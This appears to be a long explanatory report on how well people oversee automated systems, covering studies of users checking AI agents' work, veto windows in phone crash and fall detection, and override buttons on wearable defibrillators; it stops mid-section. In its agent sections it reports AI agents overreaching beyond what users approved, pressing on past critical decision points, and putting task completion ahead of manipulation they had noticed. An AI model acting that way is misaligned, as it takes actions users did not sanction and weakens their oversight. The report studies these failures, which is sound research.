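Almost all participants checked something, but they often didn't check the right thing. Over both rounds, they went beyond the compulsory check in 65 tasks but tested a risk specific to the task in only 40, which was the largest drop between steps. In many of the other tasks, they reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own program. Participants who tested a relevant risk mostly succeeded. They exposed the defect in 35 of those 40 tasks, understood what they saw in 30 and fixed the program in 26. A confirmation screen with only the question "Is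 this correct?" doesn't help users know where to look.

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. These ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people used the scale differently.

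People who caught a defect also spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent on the repair. But they also spent a larger share of the task not typing, about 62% compared with 43%, probably because they were reading and thinking. Software that treats frequent taps as a sign of attention could therefore rate less attentive users as more attentive.

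Dissanayake and colleagues also had participants wear eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch. Neither the watch's heart and breathing measures nor the eye-tracking data reliably distinguished people who fixed a defect from those who missed it. The study therefore offers no basis today for a phone agent that holds back its next action when a watch detects that its owner has stopped paying attention, and waits until she looks again. Averages over a whole task may hide short lapses, so better methods could still find a usable signal.

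Performance nearly doubled in the second round, while confidence hardly changed. Between rounds, participants had seen the results of their first three programs, and one said that learning of a failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Participants did not check more often than before, but their checks were better targeted. Practice with the tasks may account for some of the improvement.

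That improvement would probably be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory. Phone users rarely receive a marked list of the mistakes they approved. Four of the six programs also contained a defect, far more than anybody would tolerate from a commercial agent, and long runs of correct work seem likely to make people less watchful. In one result that supports this, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. This suggests that a single correct program may undo the warning effect of a visible failure, but only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks differed, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

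Knowledge of the subject helped more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is mildly encouraging for phone agents, because people know their own address and usual coffee order well. It is also a reason not to apply these percentages to phones. Even within the study, participants fixed between 8% of defects on the hardest task and 75% on the billing task.

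### Watching an agent as it works

In both experiments, participants decided at their own pace, whereas a live agent moves on to the next screen while the person supervising it is still making sense of the last one.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested such supervision on websites they built with 16 kinds of dark pattern. A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data with advertisers. In one phase, six agents worked alone. They often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when their written reasoning mentioned it, they tended to put finishing the task first. In another phase, people either did the tasks themselves or supervised an agent.

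According to the paper's text, supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in its results table the avoidance rate rose for only ten patterns, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. Both compare supervisors with people who did the tasks by hand, so they don't show how much supervisors improved on an unsupervised agent.

Some gains were large, with avoidance of pre-selected settings rising from 33% to 80% and avoidance of trick questions from 45% to 82%. Avoidance fell in two cases, from 40% to 25% for sites that demanded unnecessary registration and from 100% to 91% for claims about what other customers were buying. The percentages appear to come from groups of about a dozen people (91.7%, for instance, is 11 out of 12), so one person can move a rate by 8 or 10 points. The drop from 100% to 91% probably means that one supervisor fell for the claim.

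Supervisors avoided more dark patterns than people working alone, even though they noticed them slightly less often. Asked whether they had been aware of a dark pattern, supervisors answered "no" 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people working alone. Supervisors often ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so escaped manipulations they had never identified. Stopping at the first surprise is a good policy on a hostile website, but on an honest one it would also end many tasks that were going well, which the avoidance rates don't measure.

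The interface made supervision harder. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and another showed its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the panels, and they often missed actions because the display changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example whether it had picked a product because it was the cheapest. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected and never saw the alternatives on the same page. But when the agent asked for confirmation, as it did before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action. Prompts therefore get people's attention, although Yan's participants did not always refuse an action even when they were paying attention to it.

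*Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, a Northeastern University article about the research, says that the supervisors watched a recorded video of the agent rather than a live session. The agents were older systems from 2025, and current ones may recognise more of these tricks. The supervisors' difficulties seem less likely to have changed, since they come from following two moving displays and from seeing only what the agent chose.

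If it is hard to intervene while an agent is working, people can instead settle more before it starts. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely the person stayed involved. The agent took problematic actions less often with plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening once such an action was visible did not improve as much.

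That result fits the timing condition well. Someone correcting a plan reads a fixed text before the agent acts, and doesn't have to spot one bad action in a stream of good ones. But a plan cannot cover everything. It may say "choose the cheapest delivery option" without mentioning the pre-ticked insurance box on a page the agent has not opened yet. Chen and colleagues also found, from participants' accounts, that intervention depended on whether people could recognise a risky moment as one that called for judgement. Keeping a stop button on the screen was not enough. No strategy was rated best on every subjective measure, so a maker that chose by user satisfaction could easily miss the advantage of planning. Gemini's plan review on Android is the nearest equivalent on a phone, but it appears only when the assistant determines that it is needed.

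People also differ in how they supervise. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* introduces CowCorpus, a collection of 400 web sessions in which real users worked with an agent, containing more than 4,200 human and agent actions. The paper identifies four patterns of interaction, including hands-off supervision and hands-on oversight. It also reports that agents often carry on past critical decision points, or ask for confirmation when none is necessary. Once an agent has passed such a point, even an attentive user can only correct a mistake, for example by cancelling a booking or fixing a form, and can no longer prevent it.

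Users supervise agents in different ways, which is a problem for any fixed schedule of prompts. A user who follows every step does not need a pause to review what she has just seen, while a hands-off user may see only the pauses. Phone agents that run in the background encourage hands-off use, so most phone users will probably be less attentive than the people who sat and watched an agent in the experiments.

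### How often to check

An agent that asks the user to confirm every step wastes time, while one that asks only at the end lets an early mistake spoil every later step. Researchers have modelled this trade-off to decide where an agent should pause. They started from what users do at a pause, which is to confirm the work or, if something is wrong, find the error, correct it and have the agent redo the affected steps.

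A simplified model, which is not the researchers' own formula, shows the tradeoff between time spent checking and time spent repeating work. Suppose a task has n steps, each of which takes the agent t seconds and goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The person checks the work after every k steps, and each check takes c seconds. If she finds a mistake, the agent repeats all the steps since the previous check. Assume for now that she catches every mistake.

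A run of k steps is free of mistakes with probability (1 − p)^k, so it takes 1/(1 − p)^k attempts on average. Each attempt costs kt + c seconds, and the task has n/k runs. The expected total time is therefore

T(k) = n (t + c/k) / (1 − p)^k

Checking less often reduces c/k, but it also reduces the denominator, which increases the time spent repeating work. With 12 steps of 5 seconds each, 6-second checks and a 5% chance of error per step, the task takes an average of 139 seconds if the user checks after every step, 122 if they check only at the end, and 96 if they check after every fourth step. The best interval depends heavily on the agent's error rate. At 1%, a single check at the end is fastest, at about 74 seconds. A designer who wants to save time should therefore ask for fewer checks as the agent improves, which also gives the user less practice in finding its mistakes.

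The researchers tested their own model with 48 people, each of whom used both intermediate confirmations and a single confirmation at the end. Intermediate confirmations cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Neither figure measures how many mistakes people caught.

That matters because the assumption of perfect checking is false. Suppose instead that the person catches a faulty run with probability q and otherwise accepts it. Write g for (1 − p)^k, the chance that a run is correct. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways: the run is correct, or it is faulty and she accepts it, or it is faulty and the agent repeats it. The probability that a run finally goes through with a mistake in it is

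r = (1 − g)(1 − q) / (1 − q(1 − g))

and the probability that the whole task does is 1 − (1 − r)^(n/k). Let q be 0.5, roughly the share of silent defects that participants fixed in the second round of the coding study, and let the error rate be 5% again. Without any checks, 46% of tasks end with a mistake. With one check at the end the figure is 30%, with a check every four steps 28%, and with a check after every step 27%.

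So more frequent checks save time up to a point, but they hardly make the result more reliable if people are no better at catching mistakes at each check. They would help more if a short stretch of work were easier to judge than a long one, which is plausible but would have to be measured. The formula also assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step. A sent email or a completed payment cannot be undone, so checking before such a step matters more than the number of other checks.

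Another approach is to make each check easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies on how people find errors in the work of a computer-use agent, a program that operates a computer or browser for its user. A redesigned view of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Faster checking is useful, but people who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to recheck the agent's work.

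### Which designs changed the outcome

Reviewing a plan in advance seems the most promising way to reduce mistakes without requiring much vigilance. The evidence is an association from one study with 48 people, but the mechanism makes sense, because people don't have to notice a problem that never arises. A firm "never" rule has the same advantage where a person can commit to one. An "ask" rule does not, and Yan's participants were less protected by their rules than by approving every action, although the rules spared them about seven prompts.

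Approving each action changed outcomes compared with user-written rules, but it is a weak safeguard on its own because about 40% of the overreach still got through. Visible failures in the coding study also helped, mostly with the faulty program itself, though they may have made people more careful with the next one. An agent could imitate a visible failure by reporting what it has not verified, such as which branch of a restaurant would prepare the order. None of these studies tested such a message.

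Intermediate confirmations and the redesigned view of an agent's steps have saved users time, been preferred by users or increased their confidence. Those benefits may appeal to makers commercially, but they are not evidence that users catch more mistakes.

The evidence for phones is mixed. Tang's participants missed mistakes even though they could see the agent's plan and actions on a computer, and a phone user has a smaller screen and is often in another app. But a dinner order is easier to judge than a Python program, and the checkout page shows the restaurant, dishes and price together. People would probably notice a wrong dish, but they seem more likely to miss a pre-ticked tip or subscription, because it looks like an ordinary part of the page and they did not see the agent leave it ticked.

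Interface designers have begun to address users' brief attention. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's task may run for minutes or hours while its user looks at it for a few seconds at a time, so the display should show the current state and the available actions without making the user read back through a conversation. The paper presents a desktop prototype built this way. It also describes AgentLens, a system for phones that lets an agent work in the background and places an overlay on the screen when it needs the user. Both designs could help users notice and understand a problem sooner. They might not have led Yan's participants to refuse the lounge pass, however, since those participants already had a clear description in front of them.

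A phone maker could test whether its users catch an agent's mistakes by planting wrong items and extra charges in test orders and counting how many users pay anyway. Some of these orders should follow a long run of correct ones, because most real mistakes will too.

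## Phones and watches that call for help unless cancelled

Fall detection and car-crash detection act if the user doesn't respond, whereas a phone agent that stops at the payment page keeps waiting, and the worst outcome is usually that dinner isn't ordered. When the sensors in a phone or watch register what looks like a hard fall or a severe crash, the device sounds an alarm and starts a veto window. If nobody cancels before the window ends, the device calls the emergency services.

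A phone or watch has to call for help when its user doesn't respond to an alert, because the people who most need the call can't approve it. Entrepreneur's *A Cincinnati Father Collapsed Alone at His House* describes how Mohammad Islam passed out while taking out the rubbish. He remembers nothing after that. His Apple Watch detected the fall, got no response and called 911. Doctors later found blood clots in his lungs.

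People sometimes fail to respond to the alert even when they don't need help. An unconscious driver doesn't respond, but neither does an uninjured skier whose phone is at the bottom of a pocket.

### From the impact to the call

Apple's crash detection uses an accelerometer, a gyroscope, GPS, a barometer and a microphone, as The Colorado Sun reported in December 2022. The accelerometer can measure up to 256 times the force of gravity, according to Jalopnik's *8 Things Your iPhone Does As You Flip Your Car*. The software also checks for signs that the phone is travelling in a car, such as a Bluetooth link to the vehicle, quickly changing Wi-Fi networks, or engine and road noise. To detect falls, Apple's watch uses the wrist's path and the acceleration at impact. Google's Pixel Watch runs a machine-learning model on the watch itself. Google trained the model on human and simulated falls, according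 to Unadkat and Shi (2023) in *Google Pixel Watch can now detect when you fall*.

The makers' support pages give these timings for a user who does nothing:

| Feature | Before the final countdown | Final countdown | Silence before the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, car crash | 10-second alert | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Apple Watch, fall | Alert, then about a minute without movement | 30 seconds | About 90 seconds |
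| Pixel Watch, car crash | None | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Pixel Watch, fall | About 30 seconds without movement | 60 seconds | About 90 seconds |

After a suspected crash, Apple shows the user a slider that calls for help at once and a way to dismiss the alert. If she uses neither for 10 seconds, the phone starts to whoop loudly, vibrate hard and flash its lights. When the countdown ends, the device places the call and plays a recorded message with its location every five seconds. The message is quieter after the first time so that anyone nearby can talk to the operator. On a Pixel Watch, the user cancels by tapping "I'm OK", and the alarm can override Do Not Disturb.

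If an Apple Watch detects a fall but also detects that the wearer is moving, it waits for a response and does not call for help automatically. The alert therefore works as a confirmation request for a wearer who is moving and as a veto window for one who is lying still. Movement helps in interpreting a lack of response, but it doesn't show that the wearer is able to respond, since an injured person may crawl or stagger without being able to use a touchscreen. Apple describes no such movement check for crash detection.

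Google's Pixel Watch also responds to a more urgent emergency, when it finds no pulse. According to Google, the watch vibrates and checks in with the wearer, then adds a loud sound and a countdown after about 15 seconds. Any movement or pulse dismisses the check-in.

All of this detection can run without a connection, but calling for help requires one. Apple's devices need a mobile signal, Wi-Fi calling or, on some models and in some countries, a satellite connection. The Wi-Fi version of the Pixel Watch needs its phone nearby, and Google's crash detection does not work in airplane mode or with Battery Saver on. Apple also warns that in rare places the emergency line opens with a menu ("Press 1 for…") that the device cannot answer.

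### The ski season of 2022–23

Apple introduced crash detection in September 2022 and turned it on by default. When ski season began within weeks, the software often registered skiers' speed, sudden stops and falls as car crashes. The Colorado Sun collected the December figures below from dispatch centres in Colorado. The January figure comes from The New York Times' *‘My Watch Thinks I’m Dead’* (2023).

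| Dispatch centre | Automated calls |
|---|---|
| Summit County, one December weekend | 71, none of them an emergency |
| Summit County, 13 to 22 January | 185 |
| Pitkin County (Aspen) | 15 to 20 a day |
| Vail | About 20 a day |
| Grand County (Winter Park) | 20 to 30 a day |

A dispatch supervisor in Summit County, Utah, told KPCW that her centre got three to five alerts a day from skiers early in the season and 20 to 25 in busy periods (*apple technology helps local dispatchers handle skiing accidents*, 2022). The station attributed these to the watch's older fall detection rather than crash detection, so the movement check evidently doesn't screen out every tumble.

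A silent call takes far more work than a wrong number. In Summit County, Colorado, a dispatcher called the phone back. If nobody answered, a sheriff's officer tried calling and texting, then asked the ski patrol to look. By about noon on the Sunday a New York Times reporter visited, 11 of 30 calls had come from crash detection. The officer had received seven unanswered cases and passed four to the ski patrol. Between these calls, the same small team was finding an ambulance for a 78-year-old driver who had trouble breathing. Cook County, Minnesota, has one dispatcher on duty at a time, and an official there told Fox Business that false calls had used up nearly 30 hours of work (*Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*).

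Most of these skiers were conscious and could have cancelled, so the veto window failed at the first of the four durations, the time to notice. Helmets and layers of clothing muffled the alarm. Pitkin County's dispatch director, Brett Loeb, thought that others felt the vibration but took it for an ordinary call that they didn't want to answer while enjoying their skiing. Macworld's *How to stop Apple Watch accidentally calling 911/999* gives other examples of people failing to cancel, including at noisy festivals, on roller coasters where riders can't reach the screen, and a colleague who might well have cancelled but panicked when the siren went off and tapped the wrong button.

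Dispatchers began to take the calls less seriously. In late December, Grand County's sheriff told operators to ignore crash-detection calls from the slopes if nobody was on the line. He reasoned that none had been a real emergency so far, and that somebody usually passes a fallen skier and can call. This policy is a product of alarm fatigue, and it removes help from the people Apple built the feature for, those who cannot speak.

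A run of false calls doesn't rule out rare real ones, though the sheriff's reasoning was sensible for a busy ski slope. If 4% of silent calls were real, 71 calls in a row would all be false about one time in twenty (0.96⁷¹ ≈ 0.055). At 25 calls a day, a 4% rate would mean one real emergency a day on average. Grand County had a longer run of calls to judge from, but once its operators stopped following up, they lost their best way to find out whether a silent call was real.

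In the same December week, the feature also worked as intended when two iPhones alerted Vail's dispatchers at the same moment after both owners had been in a car crash.

### What Apple changed

Apple sent four people to watch Summit County's dispatchers for a day in January. It had already released software updates in December, which CTV News linked to complaints from rescue teams in British Columbia (*Apple crash detection feature causing false alarms for B.C. Search and Rescue*). Summit County's sheriff said in December that Apple had told him in the autumn about an update that would reduce the calls, but that his county's numbers had not changed. Nobody seems to have published before-and-after counts showing how much the later updates helped.

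By April 2023, Apple was also telling users to stay on the line and explain an accidental call rather than hang up, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Directs Users Not to Hang Up on Operators* (2023). This gives users a late chance to cancel by speaking to the operator, but it doesn't help a skier who doesn't know her phone is calling.

The clearest change is the longer countdown. An older version of Apple's support page listed a 10-second alert and a 10-second countdown, so the call went out after 20 seconds. Apple's guide to watchOS 9, the 2022 watch software, gives the same total. Its guide to watchOS 11, from 2024, lists the current 10-second alert and 30-second countdown. Apple doubled the time to cancel from 20 to 40 seconds between those two guides, and gives no reason on its current page.

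Users can also override crash detection by switching it off. Aspen Mountain put up signs advising skiers to update their software or disable the feature. Macworld reports that calls fell by 40 to 60 percent when the organisers of a 2023 festival asked visitors to disable it. But a skier who switches it off at the lift may forget to switch it back on for the icy drive home, when she is much more likely to need it.

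### Reports from 2026

More recent figures come from small fire departments. Head Topics' *iPhone crash detection feature causes false alarm surge*, a partly machine-edited rewrite of a CTV News story, reports that crews in the rural municipality of Tache, Manitoba, received four iPhone crash alerts in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 in 2026 by the time it was published. Only four of those 12 were real. In Colorado, Salaz's *Rist Canyon Volunteer Fire Department Warns of False Automated 911 Alerts* reports about five false alarms for every real emergency, counting phones and cars' own crash systems together.

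These numbers are too small to show a trend, and some of the growth may reflect more people owning newer phones. Both departments describe a different kind of failure from the one on the slopes, in which drivers leave a phone on the roof of the car and drive off. When the phone hits the road and sounds its alarm, its owner is already out of earshot.

Tache no longer sends a full crew to an iPhone alert. Its chief still recommends leaving the feature on, partly because an alert sent his crew to a burning collision between two lorries before anybody called 911.

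An alert that the wearer misses can also turn into a report of something more serious as people pass it on. In August 2026 rescuers near Oberstdorf in Germany sent four helicopters to look for a crashed plane and found a healthy, surprised hiker in a hut. His watch had reported a fall, apparently without his noticing, and Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Kuriose Bergrettung bei Oberstdorf* suggests that someone misread the report as it was passed on.

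### How many real falls a watch detects

Dispatch records can't show when a watch misses a real fall, because the watch displays no alert and starts no countdown. Apple and Google both warn that their devices cannot detect every fall. Unadkat and Shi describe tests against burpees, jumping and swimming, and claim that the watch can distinguish vigorous exercise from a hard fall, but they give neither its sensitivity (the share of real falls it detects) nor its false alarm rate. A London spin instructor told the New York Times that her Apple Watch regularly mistook her classes for accidents, then did nothing when she fell hard while running for a bus. One wearer's experience can't establish either rate, but it shows that a detector can make both errors for the same person.

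A laboratory test would not settle the matter either, because volunteers who fall on purpose know what is coming, and real falls are rare compared with the hours of ordinary movement around them. Suppose a wearer has one hard fall a year and the watch raises a false alert once every 100 days. Even if the watch detects every real fall, it would produce nearly four false alerts for each one. A field study would have to report false alerts per day of wear and find a way to identify falls the watch missed.

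### What the cancellation rate does

The number of those false alerts that reach an operator depends on how often users cancel them. In another invented example, devices raise 10,000 alerts. 500 of them are real, and all of the real ones lead to calls. If users cancel 98% of the 9,500 false alerts, 190 false calls go out and 72% of all calls are real. If users cancel 90%, 950 false calls go out and only 34% of all calls are real, so most of the calls an operator receives are false alarms.

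Neither Apple nor Google appears to publish how many alerts users cancel, and outsiders can't work it out from the calls. At Rist Canyon's ratio of five false alarms for each real emergency, 500 real calls would come with 2,500 false ones. Those could remain from 5,000 false alerts if users cancelled half, or from 125,000 if they cancelled 98%. The maker should make the alarm easier to notice and cancel if users cancelled only half, but needs a better detector if they cancelled 98%, because users are then already doing nearly all they can.

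After a Pixel owner swipes "I'm OK", the phone asks whether there was no crash or a minor one, according to Android Central's *Pixel's Car crash detection finally expands to five more countries*. If Google collects those answers, it can estimate the number of false alerts directly. Counting the people who cancel and then call for help soon afterwards would be just as useful, because a dazed driver may swipe "I'm OK" when she isn't.

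### Is a longer countdown worth the delay?

A longer countdown delays only people who cannot respond, since anyone else can call at once. What it gains depends on why users miss the alert. Suppose that 5% of users with a false alert never notice it, and that the rest take a median of 10 seconds to cancel, with a lognormal spread (log standard deviation 0.9). These figures are invented too. The share who fail to cancel within t seconds is

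0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − Φ( ln(t / 10) / 0.9 ))

| Time to cancel | Share who fail to cancel | False calls from 9,500 false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 26% | About 2,470 |
| 40 seconds | 11% | About 1,030 |
| 80 seconds | 6% | About 570 |

Lengthening the countdown from 20 to 40 seconds prevents more than 1,400 false calls but delays the call by 20 seconds for each person in real trouble. Lengthening it from 40 to 80 seconds prevents about 460 more and adds another 40 seconds of delay. At least 475 false calls remain however long the countdown is, because some users never notice it.

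On these assumptions, Apple's change seems worthwhile. An ambulance takes minutes to reach a crash, so 20 seconds is a small part of the wait, and an operator who isn't busy with a false call may answer sooner. Someone whose heart has stopped has much less time, which is a good reason for Google to start its loud countdown after only 15 seconds when the watch finds no pulse.

Once a countdown lasts 40 seconds, makers would probably gain more from alarms that people can feel through a ski jacket, and from movement checks like the one in Apple's fall detection, than from lengthening it further. Neither would help much with a phone that has fallen off a car roof, because it lies as still as an unconscious driver's phone and its owner would miss even a five-minute countdown.

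## Wearable defibrillators and the button that withholds a shock

A wearable cardioverter-defibrillator is a vest that monitors its wearer's heart and gives an electric shock when it detects a rhythm that could kill. It gives the shock unless the wearer presses its response buttons in time, much as a watch places an emergency call unless the wearer cancels during the countdown. Both the potential benefit and the risk are greater than with the watch. A shock can save somebody whose heart has stopped pumping, but a mistaken shock is painful and can itself set off a dangerous rhythm or stop the heart, as Dang, Lacour and colleagues (2024) note in *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators*.

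Doctors prescribe the vest for a few weeks or months, while a patient's risk of sudden cardiac death is high but may be temporary. Many wearers have recently had a heart attack that left the heart pumping weakly. *Sudden cardiac death while waiting* (Israel, Staudacher and colleagues, 2022) reports that, under guidelines, doctors should wait at least 40 days after a heart attack before implanting a permanent defibrillator, and that some patients recover enough in the meantime not to need one.

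The vest is older technology than a phone agent and largely uses a fixed algorithm for detection. But it has been on the market since 2001 and sends its alarms to an online network where doctors can review them, so there are years of records of what wearers did when it was about to shock them.

### From a fast heartbeat to a shock

*Multiparameter Monitoring with a Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillator* (Rohrer, Manninger and colleagues, 2021) describes the longest-established model, the LifeVest, made by the US company ZOLL. Four electrodes in a belt record the heart's electrical signal, and software calculates the heart rate. The vest monitors for two rhythms. In ventricular tachycardia (VT), the heart's lower chambers beat too fast, and the person may faint or stay awake. In ventricular fibrillation (VF), these chambers quiver and pump almost no blood, so the person loses consciousness within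 seconds. The standard thresholds are 150 beats per minute for VT and 200 for VF, and doctors can adjust them.

A high heart rate alone does not trigger a shock, because exercise also raises it. The software next checks how suddenly the fast rhythm began, how steady it is, and how well the shape of each beat matches a template of the patient's normal heartbeat. Electrodes on the skin can't record the upper and lower chambers separately, so VT is harder to distinguish from a harmless fast rhythm that starts in the upper chambers.

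*High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) reports that the vest takes 5 to 6 seconds to recognise a suspicious rhythm and another 10 to confirm it. It then vibrates, sounds a loud siren and plays a spoken warning to bystanders that a shock is coming. If nobody presses the buttons, the pads release a contact gel and deliver the shock. The vest can give up to five shocks in one episode.

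The response time depends on the rhythm. Dang and colleagues report 60 seconds for VT in most of their patients and 25 seconds for VF in all of them. The longer time for VT makes medical sense, since VT may stop by itself while VF leaves the brain without a blood supply.

Shocks in ordinary use come slightly later. Ringquist, Bianco and Tung (2026), in *Heart Rate Threshold Settings for Ventricular Tachycardia in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillators*, studied US patients who were shocked for VT in 2021 and 2022. Among those who did not press the buttons, the median time from onset to shock was 67 seconds for rates of 150 to 170 and 33 seconds for faster rates, many of which had presumably passed the VF threshold. If recognition and confirmation take up the first 15 seconds, the wearer has about 50 seconds to press in the slower case and fewer than 20 in the faster one. (Kovacs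 and colleagues say that the alarm sequence lasts at least 30 seconds, which fits these figures only if they count from the first recognition.)

### How the button tests for consciousness

Pressing the button shows only that the wearer is conscious, which means enough blood is reaching her brain for the shock to wait. If she has fainted, she can't press it, and the vest delivers the shock. She doesn't have to judge whether the vest's diagnosis is right. She couldn't, because a racing heart feels much the same whichever chamber drives it, and she has no ECG trace to look at.

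Pressing the button postpones the shock but does not switch off detection. As long as the software still detects a dangerous rhythm, the alarms start again, and the wearer has to keep showing that she is awake. If she presses once and then faints, she should still get a shock. This is an advantage over a watch, where a dazed driver who taps "I'm OK" ends the countdown to an emergency call and may then pass out.

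The test can go wrong in three ways. A wearer may get a shock she doesn't need because she is asleep, confused or unable to reach the buttons. A conscious wearer may press them during a rhythm that does need a shock, and so delay it. A bystander who pressed the buttons for an unconscious wearer would also defeat the test.

Wearers are better prepared than people who buy a watch, because the manufacturer trains them and doctors are supposed to prescribe the vest only to people who can handle it. Israel and colleagues estimate that about 10 to 15% of potential patients can't operate it correctly. The published results therefore come from people who were selected and trained to press a button.

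### Shocks given and shocks withheld

In *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* (2020), Veltmann, Winter and colleagues report on WEARIT-II-Europe, a registry of patients at 30 German centres. Of the 781 patients analysed, ten had appropriate shocks, for 13 episodes of VT or VF, and one shock was enough each time. Two patients had an inappropriate shock, both for a rapid rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart. Another 22 patients pressed the buttons to withhold shocks in 47 episodes.

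The only large randomised trial, VEST, assigned 2,302 people with a recent heart attack and a weak heart to medication alone or medication plus the vest. In *Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring*, Duncker, Ding and colleagues (2021) report 20 appropriate and 9 inappropriate shocks in the trial. When the investigators first presented the results in March 2018, Healio (2018) reported 10 inappropriate shocks and that 70 participants had aborted shocks by pressing the button.

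In *Predictors of ventricular tachyarrhythmia in patients with a wearable cardioverter defibrillator*, Kreimer, Koepsel and colleagues (2024) followed 1,675 patients at nine centres in Germany and Switzerland and had records of button use for 1,393 of them.

| | Patients with a vest | Had an appropriate shock | Had an inappropriate shock | Withheld a shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEARIT-II-Europe | 781 | 10 (1.3%) | 2 (0.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |
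| VEST, vest group | 1,524 | 20 (1.3%) | 9 (0.6%) | 70 (4.6%) |
| Nine-centre registry | 1,675 | 44 (2.6%) | 4 (0.2%) | 521 of 1,393 (37.4%) |

The shock figures in the first two columns are roughly consistent across the three groups, but the last column ranges from 3% to 37%. All three groups wore the same make of vest, so this range probably reflects differences in what the researchers counted. Veltmann and colleagues counted button presses only when the heart really was beating abnormally, and excluded presses made in response to electrical noise. Kreimer and colleagues don't mention this restriction. VEST's low figure is hard to explain by a lack of alarms, since 72% of its vest group had an arrhythmia alarm, according to Cardiovascular Business.

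VEST did not show that the vest prevents arrhythmic deaths. They occurred in 1.6% of the vest group and 2.4% of the control group, a difference that chance could explain. The main problem seems to have come before any alarm, since only 12 of the 48 people in the vest group who died were wearing the vest at the time.

### What sets off the alarms

Dang and colleagues reviewed the records of 134 patients who received a LifeVest at a Berlin hospital between 2014 and 2020 and wore it for an average of 71.5 days, about 20 hours a day. The vests gave 3,019 false alarms, which affected 78 patients (58%).

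Nearly all of these (2,917) were artefacts, electrical noise that the software misread as a heartbeat. The usual causes are movement and poor contact between skin and electrode. In the other 102, the signal was good but the software misclassified it, for instance when a normal heartbeat sped up or the upper chambers of the heart were fibrillating. Patients whose heartbeat gave a stronger signal at the start had fewer artefacts, which suggests that a well-fitting vest helps. Patients on certain drugs that increase urine output also had fewer artefacts. The researchers suggest these patients sweat less, but did not measure sweat.

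Affected patients had an average of 6.1 false alarms a month, but the standard deviation was 21.6, so a small number of patients must have had many alarms and most had few. Kovacs and colleagues found the same pattern in the Swiss registry of 456 patients. The mean was 24.4 alarms per patient per month, but the median was 3. Of these patients, 49 averaged at least one alarm a day and 132 had none.

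The Berlin patients ended 1,842 of the false alarms (61%) by pressing the button, 1.9 times on average. The other 1,177 stopped by themselves, and none of the false alarms led to a shock. Pressing the button repeatedly often stressed patients so much that their hearts sped up, which makes it harder for the software to assess their heart rhythm correctly.

Very few alarms are correct. Kovacs and colleagues confirmed VT or VF in 111 of 10,653 alarms (about 1%), although they checked only recordings that lasted at least 30 seconds. In Hamburg, Nägele, Groene and colleagues (*Experience with a Wearable Cardioverter-defibrillator in 436 Patients*, 2022) judged 38 of 3,135 alarms (1.2%) to be correct. All 38 were triggered by short runs of VT that ended without a shock.

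Vest wearers hear 99 false alarms for each real one, which could easily cause alarm fatigue, but they can't safely ignore the siren as a skier can ignore her phone, because the vest will shock them if they do. They could take the vest off, but neither Dang nor Kovacs found that patients with more alarms wore it for fewer hours a day on average. Still, ten of the Berlin patients gave up the vest early, for reasons that included discomfort, false alarms and the fear of being mistaken for an assassin. One man stopped wearing it because of frequent artefacts, although the button had worked every time, and then suffered sudden cardiac death. His is the clearest documented case of harm from false alarms in these studies.

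### Conscious wearers who did not press

*Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* (2016), by Wäßnig, Günther and colleagues, contains the largest collection of cases in which wearers failed to press the buttons. It analysed the records of 6,043 German wearers, and two of the researchers worked for ZOLL. Twenty-six patients (0.4%) received inappropriate shocks. In 13 of these cases, the software had misread the signal and the wearer did not press the buttons. The cause of the misreading was noise in eight cases, double-counted heartbeats in four and a lost signal in one. These patients' hearts were not in a dangerous rhythm, so the patients were presumably awake or asleep rather than unconscious.

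Wäßnig and colleagues attribute the inappropriate shocks partly to a "patient decision not to interrupt the treatment sequence", but the records show only that nobody pressed the button. A patient who slept through the vibration, panicked or had the monitor trapped under her would leave the same record as one who chose not to press it.

These failures are rare compared with the number of false alarms. Wäßnig and colleagues do not report how many false alarms their patients had, but other studies allow a rough estimate. The Berlin patients had about 115 per year of wear. At that rate, Wäßnig's patients would have had about 130,000 over their combined 1,124 years of wear, or 5,000 for each inappropriate shock. The Hamburg rate of about 48 a year gives some 2,000 for each shock. Many false alarms stop without a press, but the override still works far more reliably than the countdowns that skiers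 missed. This could be because the vest vibrates against the body and keeps sounding, and because its wearer has practised one simple response and knows what will happen if she doesn't give it.

### Presses that delayed a needed shock

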